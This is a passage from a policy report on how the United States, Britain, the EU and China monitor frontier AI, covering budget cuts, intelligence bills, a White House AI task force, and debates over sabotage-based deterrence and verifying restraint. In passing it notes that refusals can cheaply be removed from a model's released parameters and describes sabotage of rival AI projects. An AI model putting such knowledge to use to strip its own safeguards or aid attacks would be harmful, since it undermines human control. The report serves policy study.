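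The memorandum might make monitoring harder in one respect. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that agencies must end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology. Anthropic, which sought such limits, also supplied most of the published figures on Chinese distillation. A company can share evidence without a government contract, but it may be less willing after losing one.

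### What the government cut

While the White House was adding tasks, officials were shrinking some of the offices best placed to carry them out. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, announced she would reduce her office, ODNI, by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. She closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote long-range forecasts for the National Intelligence Council, the body that produces the agencies' joint estimates. She also moved the main work of ODNI's centres for cyber threats and weapons proliferation into other parts of the office. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) had proposed changes in July, including transferring the proliferation centre and abolishing various positions and councils.

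Gabbard argued that the office had become bloated and duplicated the agencies' work. A smaller coordinating staff can work well if one agency holds most of the evidence on a subject. Evidence on AI is spread across the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and several intelligence agencies, so losing coordinators probably matters more.

The Pentagon also closed its Office of Net Assessment on the orders of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who in March 2025 reassigned its staff and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his department's priorities. The office had spent five decades comparing American military strength with that of rivals, often looking 20 years or more ahead. Senator Chuck Grassley had complained for years that it spent money on outside studies instead of producing net assessments.

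Congress may cut further. The Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027 would abolish the intelligence agencies' innovation unit and their chief data officer, and end a foreign-language programme that includes partnerships with educational institutions. Agencies still need people who can tell when a translation is wrong or judge what a Chinese official meant, even though AI can now translate much of what Chinese laboratories publish.

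### The bills for fiscal year 2027

Congress authorises the intelligence agencies' work in an annual act. The AI provisions in the fiscal year 2026 act, which is now law, mostly concern how the agencies use AI themselves, and one bans DeepSeek from their systems.

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill for 2027 by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. The bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote on 5 August, when the committee printed its report. The House committee has approved a separate version. Provisions often disappear before the two chambers agree on a text. For example, the House tried to reform open-source intelligence in its bill for 2026, but Federal News Network reported that none of those changes survived.

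The most important Senate provision for monitoring foreign AI would require a risk analysis before the government licenses AI exports. The Senate Intelligence Committee said it knew of no formal mechanism to ensure that the president and Congress received such an analysis before a major export. The National Intelligence Council would write each analysis with the CIA and NSA. The requirement would cover advanced chips, chip-making machines, the parameters of American models and any AI agreement with a foreign government. Analysts would examine the buyer's dealings with China, the likely uses of the technology and how American intelligence could check that the buyer kept its promises.

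These reports would give officials better evidence for decisions that are hard to reverse, but they would also take a lot of analysts' time. If the requirement covered every licence, the council might spend more effort on routine chip sales to friendly countries than on Chinese laboratories. Congress could avoid this by requiring reports only for sales above a certain size, or by letting one report cover similar sales to the same country.

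Several other Senate provisions would bring intelligence officers closer to industry. One would let them work temporarily at technology companies. Another would require the NSA's AI Security Center to offer outside researchers a place to test models, including unreleased ones. The committee also told counterintelligence officials and the FBI to exchange information with AI developers about foreign spying, sabotage and attempts to copy American models. It had repeatedly heard that the government was failing to engage with leading AI companies on these threats. It suggested faster security clearances, or one-time permission to read particular secrets, for some of the companies' staff.

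The House Intelligence Committee wants to write the NSA's centre into law and expand its role, which would make it harder for an NSA director to close. The committee also wants to create a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies. Biden's director of national intelligence appointed one, but Federal News Network reported that it was unclear whether anyone still held the job.

According to the committee's summary, none of the 11 AI sections in the Senate bill requires a regular estimate of how advanced Chinese AI is. The bill would create a task force to warn of Chinese military action against Taiwan, so the committee was willing to order a warning system where it saw the need. The committee may have asked for more on AI in the bill's classified annex.

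### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence since July, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The new body is a task force with a deadline, although he had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, a permanent branch of the military. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That gives it until about 12 February 2027.

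The force will report to Trump and his chief of staff on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* based this list on media accounts of the charter because the White House had released few details. The force has also asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use technologies, and the control of AI models.

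None of these accounts describes the force as responsible for monitoring foreign AI, and its specific tasks mostly concern American companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, will build a system through which AI developers report breaches, hacks and ways round their safeguards. Such a system could still reveal something about rivals. For instance, if several American companies reported similar break-ins in the same week, analysts might trace them to one Chinese group looking for a particular kind of model.

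Developers might not report everything, and the force has not yet decided whether to recommend a law requiring them to. Clayton's main job gives him little power to compel them. The Senate's bill for 2027 would state explicitly that the Director of National Intelligence has no police or subpoena powers.

Clayton's two roles also create a conflict. As intelligence director, he oversees judgements about how close China is to the United States. As head of the force, he leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). An estimate that China was six weeks behind would support that view, while an estimate of two years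 would weaken it.

There is no public sign that Clayton has changed an estimate, and he may be able to get intelligence to policymakers faster than his predecessors could. But analysts who know what their director has argued in public may soften a finding before he sees it.

### Three designs for reform

Reformers have proposed several ways to bring this work together. SCSP, the policy group that compiled Anthropic's figures on distillation, wants a new intelligence office for economic security and emerging technology. Its *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* proposes that this office and the National Intelligence Council regularly compare American and foreign technology, with help from companies in the United States and allied countries. They would brief Congress and the public every year.

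The joint organisation that IFP proposed, with staff from the CIA, NSA and FBI, would mainly collect secrets about Chinese technology and give warning.

CAISI could also grow into the centre of a new agency, as Martijn Rasser proposes in his plan for reviewing American models. A version of that plan designed for monitoring would give CAISI enough staff to test every important foreign model quickly, and let its director take urgent findings straight to the National Security Council.

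| Design choice | Technology and economic office | Joint organisation on China | Larger CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body or several | One office combines other agencies' work | Three agencies collect and analyse together | Remains one of several |
| Technical or intelligence home | Intelligence | Intelligence | Technical |
| Secrecy or publication | Secret work with a yearly public briefing | Almost entirely secret | Mostly public |
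| Independence from policy | Works for a director who now also leads AI policy | Its three parent agencies have different chiefs | Works for a secretary who promotes American industry |

Combining the work in one body makes it easier to connect evidence. A CIA source's report about an internal model is more useful to an analyst who has just seen the company's released model fail the same task. But a single body can also agree on the wrong conclusion, as the joint committee that forecast the Soviet bomb did. Separate offices can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same reports. CAISI and Epoch AI measure China's lag separately, so each is a useful check on the other.

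The best arrangement is probably to merge secret collection, as IFP suggests, but keep CAISI's testing separate. Intelligence analysts would then have an outside measurement to compare with their sources, and would have to explain any disagreement.

Keeping the testers in a technical agency has practical advantages. CAISI can talk to engineers without the reviews that intelligence officers face, hire specialists who don't yet have clearances, and work openly with its British counterpart. But it has no spies, so it will learn little about models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. The America First Policy Institute argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that only the federal government can evaluate foreign AI and coordinate classified threat assessments across agencies. As an example of what a small office could achieve, it argues that officials could have foreseen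 the industry's electricity shortage years earlier by tracking how much compute developers were using and extending the trend, which would have required no secret information.

Publishing results lets outsiders find mistakes, as they can with CAISI's cost comparison. It also lets the government warn companies and allies without access to classified reports. But Chinese developers can learn from published results what the testers look for, and a published estimate that draws on a secret source could expose the source. The Senate's plan for export assessments is a reasonable compromise, with an unclassified report and, where necessary, a secret annex. If an agency had to publish its main estimate every year, outsiders could compare each forecast with what Chinese developers later released.

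Independence is the hardest of the four to secure, because each of these bodies answers to someone with a policy to defend. Lutnick used CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek to promote American AI. A more serious case involved the National Intelligence Council, which SCSP and the Senate would both rely on. In May 2025 Gabbard removed the council's acting chair and his deputy, weeks after it had judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing a criminal gang in the United States. That judgement contradicted the president's public case for deporting alleged members. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever her reasons, the removals could make analysts more reluctant to report unwelcome views on Chinese AI.

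A direct line to senior officials would let CAISI report a dangerous finding within hours, but it could also make the pressure worse by giving those officials a quick way to complain about a result. CAISI would need the line for secret findings, such as evidence from an unreleased American model of what a Chinese one might soon do. The White House can learn about published tests, such as CAISI's week-long assessment of Kimi K3, without it.

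Congress could reduce the risk by having the same findings sent to its intelligence committees on the same day, so that an official could not suppress them unnoticed. It could also give the heads of CAISI and the National Intelligence Council fixed terms, as Rasser suggests for his proposed review agency. The Senate's 2027 bill would write the intelligence agencies' analytic standards into law, including independence from political considerations. That would do little to protect analysts if their directors could still remove them for following the standards.

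## How do Britain, the European Union and China organise it?

Britain monitors foreign AI mainly by testing models, while the European Union does so mainly by regulating the companies that sell models in its market. China has collected foreign research through a network of state institutes since the 1950s, and also relies on its spies and armed forces.

### Britain: testers in a civilian ministry

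UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the AI industry. The institute's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and priority use of public computers worth over £1.5 billion. Its technical staff alone are over three times as numerous as CAISI's entire workforce in July 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October the British government promised UK AISI another £120 million, nearly twice its annual budget.

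UK AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. Companies voluntarily give it access before release, partly because good testers find flaws that the companies can fix. The institute says testing also gives it "privileged access to their development approaches".

This arrangement could become harder to maintain. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, writes that the institute keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese AI but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A company that voluntarily shows testers an unfinished model may show them less if the findings could lead to a fine.

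The institute has several links to the intelligence agencies. When the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in 2025, it told the institute to work with the national security community and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. That centre is part of GCHQ, which is also the institute's partner in a Laboratory for AI Security Research. Sims reported that the laboratory began with £8.22 million of public money. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, was the institute's interim director. By late November 2026 its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

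The institute also has access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was already the prime minister's AI adviser when she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She could take a worrying test result to the prime minister without going through several departments first.

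These links don't show how Britain monitors Chinese laboratories. GCHQ doesn't publish what it collects on them, and outsiders can't tell whether the institute's testers see any of it.

The AI Security Institute's clearest public finding on foreign AI is that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, but both open models are Chinese, so the result is also an estimate of China's lag. That estimate is close to CAISI's figure of about four months for GLM-5.2. The two organisations work together, most visibly in their joint test of Kimi K3, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had never shared methods.

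### What Britain gains from testing and alliances

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it, and Britain has no other frontier developer. Skill at testing models gives Britain three advantages over just buying access to American models and reading American reports about Chinese ones.

First, Britain can check what others claim. If the United States told Britain that a Chinese model was about to match the best American one, British officials could run the Chinese model themselves. They could also interpret the result, because they have tested unreleased American models and know what counts as a high score.

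Second, Britain has something to trade. Under an agreement of May 2026, its institute and Australia's will track frontier AI together and share what they learn about capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. The agreement gives Australia help from a larger team and Britain more people working on the same questions. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which makes it easier for governments that use it to compare results. Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea already belong to an international network that is developing shared test methods.

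Third, British ministers get early warning of new kinds of attack. They need this warning to protect hospitals and banks, whether or not Britain builds a frontier model.

But Britain depends on American permission to test American models. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 covered every foreign national, so it would have applied to British testers as well as Chinese customers unless Commerce gave the testers a licence. The unpublished US review scheme could also limit what companies show to Britain. If Britain lost access to unreleased American models, it could still test Chinese open-weight models, but it would find it harder to say how far they were behind the American ones.

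### The European Union: a legal right to ask

The EU can compel a foreign AI company to answer its questions. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

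The law applies to anyone who develops a model and places it on the EU market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge", according to the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 91*. A foreign company, such as one based in Beijing, therefore has duties under the law if it offers a model to Europeans, even for free.

The Commission's powers increase in steps.

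1. **Documents.** The Commission can ask for the technical records that the law makes a provider keep, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The European Commission's *Article 91* says that each request must state its purpose, its legal basis and a deadline.
2. **Tests.** The AI Office can evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate "systemic risks", meaning serious risks across the EU from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it appoint outside experts and ask for source code.
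3. **Orders.** The Commission can make a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, as Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access in the second step to include a model's parameters, the computers that run it and everything the provider's own employees can see. Evaluators may also inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. The European Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which helps keep their questions secret.

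The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but journalists had reported the requests by 26 August.

One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, outside testing and how they monitor a model after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to supply the summaries and explain how they followed copyright law.

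Providers of general-purpose models had to answer these letters, although the title of each, "Simple request for information", makes it sound optional. Under Article 91 of the act, the provider "shall supply the information requested". A "simple" request is voluntary for some other AI products.

The companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission didn't publish a list of recipients. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* (cash.ch) later named OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them, but outsiders can't tell whether the Asian companies included DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

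### Where the EU's access stops

Unlike a spy's target, a company that receives a request from the Commission knows who is asking and why, and its lawyers can prepare the answer. But that answer is an official statement that the company can be fined for falsifying, and it is often more reliable than an employee's gossip. The Commission has to be checking compliance or investigating a risk, so it couldn't lawfully demand Moonshot's records just to find out how quickly China was catching up.

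The power is also limited to models placed on the EU market, so it doesn't cover a model that a Chinese company keeps for its own researchers or offers only in China. The act excludes AI built solely for military or national security purposes, so the EU can't use it to find out what the Chinese army uses.

DeepSeek's R1 shows another gap. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. R1's took about 4 × 10^24, less than half as many. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but officials would first have to notice that it was unusually capable. Open-weight models below the systemic-risk level are also exempt from some of the documentation duties. R1, which surprised officials in Washington in January 2025, could therefore have reached Europe with few documents for the AI Office to request.

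The Commission also can't easily punish a company that has no staff, property or paying customers in Europe. It can order such a company to withdraw a model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, earn too much in Europe to ignore a request. The EU therefore has more power over companies from the United States, an ally, than over those from China.

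Staffing is another limit. Christoph says that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that there are even fewer qualified outside evaluators. He cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office now has a lead scientific adviser to help with testing, and a channel through which whistleblowers might report something that a company left out of its documents.

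The AI Office isn't an intelligence service, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, judged that European institutions had "limited strategic awareness" of progress at the frontier. They wrote before the Commission could enforce its new powers. Officials should learn more about models on sale in Europe by using those powers, but this won't replace a regular estimate of what American and Chinese laboratories are working on.

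### China: a long tradition of reading foreign science

China founded its central institute for foreign scientific information in 1956. It is now called the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China and belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its staff collect foreign journals, patents, conference papers and technical standards for ministries, laboratories and companies. The armed forces built a similar centre for defence technology. The Chinese word *qingbao* can mean either "information" or "intelligence", and the work of these institutes falls between that of a library and that of an intelligence agency.

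*Chinese Industrial Espionage* (2013), by William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi, reports that China had more than 400 major institutes of this kind by 1985, with tens of thousands of staff. That figure is too old to indicate the size of today's effort, because one analyst with a search engine can now do work that once took a roomful of people. It does show that China had made collecting foreign research a permanent task long before modern AI.

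Two Chinese specialists, Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, estimated in a 1991 textbook on collecting defence technology that open sources could meet about 80% of China's needs, leaving spies to find the rest. Hannas and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang argued in 2021 that China turns to open sources first, whereas American agencies use them mainly to support secret reporting.

Some of the results are public. In May 2023 institutes under the science ministry reported that Chinese organisations had launched 79 large language models since 2020, and compared the yearly totals with American ones. Such a count is weak evidence of quality. None of the 79 had attracted as much attention abroad as ChatGPT, which had appeared six months earlier.

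### China's watch on American AI today

Several Chinese bodies now have a reason to follow American models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* maps their responsibilities, though it is about AI safety talks rather than espionage. The Ministry of State Security handles foreign intelligence, and the internet regulator can quickly send assessments of AI threats to the top leadership. Since 2018, the armed forces have had "rapid response groups" that look for commercial breakthroughs soldiers could use. These groups have been visibly active in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an. Because they work inside China, they probably learn more about Chinese companies than American ones.

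China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. Its AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of universities and institutes. The association doesn't test models itself, although several members do. Asia Society found no sign that these members work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or that they work with the security agencies under classified conditions. China may have a secret testing unit that Asia Society didn't find.

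The Chinese security minister's warning in September 2026 about Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber shows that the leadership follows individual American models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already described those models publicly, so the warning doesn't show that China has a source inside either company.

Chinese developers may know more about American models than China's ministries do. American agencies accuse them of sending millions of requests to Claude and GPT, and engineers who use the models every day learn what each new version does well. Outsiders don't know how much of this knowledge the companies pass to the government.

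### What American openness gives China, and what is changing

An analyst in Beijing can legally learn a good deal about American AI from public sources. American researchers publish many of their methods, and American companies describe their models' abilities and dangers in safety reports. Meta and OpenAI have also released some models for download, which let military researchers in China build on Meta's Llama.

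Testing the best American models is harder, because they run only on their developers' servers, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer theirs in China. A Chinese tester has to use an intermediary, and the American company may notice the questions and close the account.

Recent restrictions make it harder for China to test American models. Companies release the most capable hacking models to vetted customers first, and sometimes only to them. The US agencies suggested giving suspicious accounts worse answers to hinder distillation, but this would also make test results less reliable. A Chinese tester who received poor answers couldn't tell whether the model was weak or the company had recognised the account.

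The American government may also be publishing less. Asia Society cites a report that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause releasing its evaluations while they carried out the president's new order. CAISI published its tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any pause was either brief or didn't cover Chinese models. Results for American models would be more useful to Beijing than results for Chinese ones.

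These restrictions probably won't stop China from monitoring foreign AI, but they will make its open-source institutes less useful for tracking the most advanced models. That will give its spies more reason to look inside American companies. The restrictions also have a drawback for the United States. Asia Society suggests that the June order may have led foreign companies to consider Chinese open models, which Washington can't switch off.

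### The three designs compared

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main bodies | UK AISI, with GCHQ working in secret | The Commission's AI Office | Information institutes, the Ministry of State Security and the armed forces |
| Basis for access | Agreements with companies | The AI Act | Public sources, commercial accounts and espionage |
| Deepest access to foreign models | American models before release | Parameters, source code and employee-level access, for models on the EU market | American open-weight models, and closed ones through intermediaries |
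| Secrecy | Publishes some tests and shares others with allies | Companies know about each request, and the law protects their secrets | Mostly secret, though built largely on open material |
| Technical depth | High, with more than 100 technical staff | Strong powers, few specialists | Skilled testers in several institutes, with no clear lead body |
| Known output | Estimates of the open-weight lag and the joint K3 test | Requests to more than 30 companies | Counts of models and occasional public warnings |

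The EU has the strongest legal right to access, since it can demand parameters that Britain has to ask for. Britain has probably learned more, though, because its testers have worked with developers for years, while the EU's AI Office only began using its powers in August 2026. The EU's advantage would grow if American companies stopped cooperating voluntarily, provided it hired enough people to examine what it received.

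Suppose an American developer had an internal model that could do most of the company's research. UK AISI might hear about the model early if the company chose to disclose it. The EU's AI Office could ask about it once the company prepared to sell it in Europe, or sooner if the company's existing safety duties covered it. China would have to notice a change in the company's papers, hiring or products, or recruit someone who worked there.

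If the developer were Chinese, neither UK AISI nor the AI Office would have any right or invitation to see the model. Britain would have to rely on GCHQ and its American allies, and the EU on whatever its member states' intelligence services chose to share.

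## Does monitoring make conflict more or less likely?

Spying on a rival's AI laboratories can anger the rival, but a government that knows little about their work may overreact to rumours. Researchers disagree about which danger is greater. They have no past conflict over an AI project to study, so they argue mostly from theory and Cold War history.

### How monitoring can steady relations

Better information calmed American fears of a missile gap in 1961, and reliable tests of Chinese models could prevent similar panics about AI. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about how much this would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when states know little about each other's abilities and may miscalculate. She suggests that a faster,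 more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competitors cut corners on safety. Monitoring could give states some of the information Kreps wants them to have without speeding up the race.

Officials have to believe a measurement before it can calm them, though, and Qian found that some Americans distrust the evaluations they already have.

### Agreements that both sides can check

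A state is unlikely to limit its own AI if it can't tell whether its rival is cheating. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. Runs above 10^22 would need approval, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility.

The limit on chips is so low because the training limit is easy to reach in secret. At the chip speed and utilisation assumed for Huawei's Horinger campus, about 370 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, while 16 chips would need more than five years. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 370 chips.

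Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would look for existing chips, partly through surprise inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. The United States and China could also check each other independently. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections might leak sensitive information and that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

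In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why inspections are harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear plants are easy to observe and have few other uses, while military and civilian AI often work the same way. Inspectors trying to tell them apart would see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies adopt standards, such as separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable.

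### How monitoring can inflame relations

A published estimate of how far China trails the United States in AI can intensify a race whether the gap is large or small. If the gap is three months, American companies can argue that they have no time for safety tests. If it is two years, Chinese leaders may fear American domination and spend more to catch up. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even when they are wrong. Keeping the estimates secret wouldn't remove this danger, because leaders act on secret estimates too.

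Jason Ross Arnold points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a spy who measures a rival's progress may also steal the secrets behind it. A laboratory that discovers the theft can't easily tell whether the spy wanted to measure its progress or take its secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union tolerated some of each other's spying, but Arnold notes that a few botched missions almost led to dangerous escalation.

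An intruder who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to damage them, so a rival could reasonably treat spying as preparation for an attack. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends that the US government track the inputs to AGI, rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing it, and prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Each step could be prudent, but a Chinese official who read all three recommendations might see monitoring as the first stage of sabotage.

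### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build *Superintelligence Strategy* around this threat. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, sabotage under MAIM comes before the rival's project is finished.

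Under the proposal, states would begin with spying and could move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally strikes on data centres. They would make this sequence clear to each other in advance, so that a small act of sabotage doesn't lead straight to war.

The strategy depends on reliable monitoring at every step.

1. The watching state has to recognise a dangerous project. From above, a data centre that is automating AI research looks like one that answers customers' questions.
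2. It has to judge how close the project is to success. Acting too early could start a conflict over nothing, and acting too late could leave the rival too strong to stop.
3. It has to find the right machines, including any that hold backup copies of the model.
4. After an attack, it has to learn whether the work has stopped or moved elsewhere.
5. The rival has to believe that others can see what it is doing. A leader who expects to hide a project won't fear sabotage. If leaders expect an attack even after they stop, because nobody could confirm that they had stopped, they have little reason to do so.

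*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers protect their systems well enough to prevent sabotage by spies and hackers, states could threaten only missile attacks, which would be "dangerously unstable".

### Can anyone see the red line?

Arnold doubts that states could tell when a rival had crossed a red line, meaning an act they had warned they wouldn't tolerate. Chips and data centres are the easiest to count, but a better algorithm may matter as much. A breakthrough might come faster than analysts could confirm it, and the work is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. A rival might also publish false information to seem less advanced. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a surge towards superintelligence.

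Others share this doubt. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, the research institute where Scher works, criticises the proposal's red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They do propose a red line: AI research that runs without people. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would give rivals time to act.

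Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could start with similarly vague warnings about AI and clarify them through regular talks.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger exists without their proposal. The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker, because the United States would know at once if its power grid failed, and an attacker would be unsure only about the American response. If a Chinese laboratory automated its research, American officials might not know that anything had happened. A vague threat can still deter, but a state that can't see the event may miss a real danger or attack over an imaginary one. Inspections would reduce that risk,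 and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals into accepting inspections. But a rival might hide its work better instead.

### When would a frightened government attack?

The same monitoring can restrain a government or provoke it, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose again that a rival makes a hidden leap in 5% of years, and that the chance of a leap is about 30% in a year with an alarm and about 1% in a year without one.

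Assume also that an attack always stops the rival. A government that weighs only the expected harm will attack when:

chance of a leap × harm if the rival succeeds > harm from attacking

| Harm from attacking | Attacks if the chance of a leap exceeds | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the harm if the rival succeeds | 10% | Never attacks | Attacks after an alarm |
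| One-fiftieth of the harm if the rival succeeds | 2% | Attacks in any year | Attacks only after an alarm |

Monitoring makes the first government more aggressive and the second less aggressive. Both would attack after every alarm, and about 70% of those attacks would be mistaken. Waiting until at least two of three independent indicators raise an alarm would prevent more than two-thirds of the mistaken attacks.

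Real governments don't decide this mechanically, and they have many options short of an attack. But the example suggests that monitoring is most likely to prevent conflict when a government already fears the worst, and most dangerous when a government that would otherwise have done nothing treats a weak warning as proof.

### How a state could show restraint

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it wouldn't use its lead to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this. A public promise probably wouldn't be enough, because AI might make the country so powerful that it no longer cared about its reputation, and a later president might have different aims.

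Spending money in advance wouldn't do much to prove that a government is peaceful either. Suppose an aggressive government expected to gain $10 trillion by dominating its rivals. It would spend $100 billion on goodwill if that stopped them from attacking first, just as a peaceful government might. A deposit that it would lose only by breaking a promise not to dominate them would be more convincing, but the deposit would have to exceed $10 trillion. Patell and Guest consider such deposits among the more promising signals, although governments have little experience with them.

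The most convincing step would be to make domination impossible, for example by building only AI that lacked the skills for it or refused to help. Rivals would then need two kinds of information.

For each model they know about, rivals would have to confirm that it couldn't or wouldn't help to dominate them, and that it wouldn't help to build a successor without the same limits. They would also have to confirm that nobody had since removed the model's refusals, which takes few resources for anyone who has its parameters.

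The second concerns models they don't know about. To show that it had no secret models, the United States might have to let rivals track large amounts of compute throughout the country. American developers closely guard much of this information, partly because it could help China build better models.

Patell and Guest think weaker evidence might be enough in practice. China can't be sure that AI would let any country dominate the others, or that the United States would want to. Reassurance therefore only has to make war look like the worse choice. Rivals' own monitoring can help, because Chinese analysts who can count America's large data centres don't have to rely entirely on American assurances. A state that wants to reassure its rivals thus has a reason to tolerate some of their monitoring.

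### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to exchange some information directly. On 25 September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the first the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November and Beijing said "in" November, according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

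Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail in a November speech. Russian state news agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as expecting the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping people in control of them. *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, quoted him as saying each side would quickly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models. He said the governments were still setting up the channel.

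Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. China's Xinhua news agency reported that Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It is unclear from public accounts whether officials also held the separate exchange promised for November.

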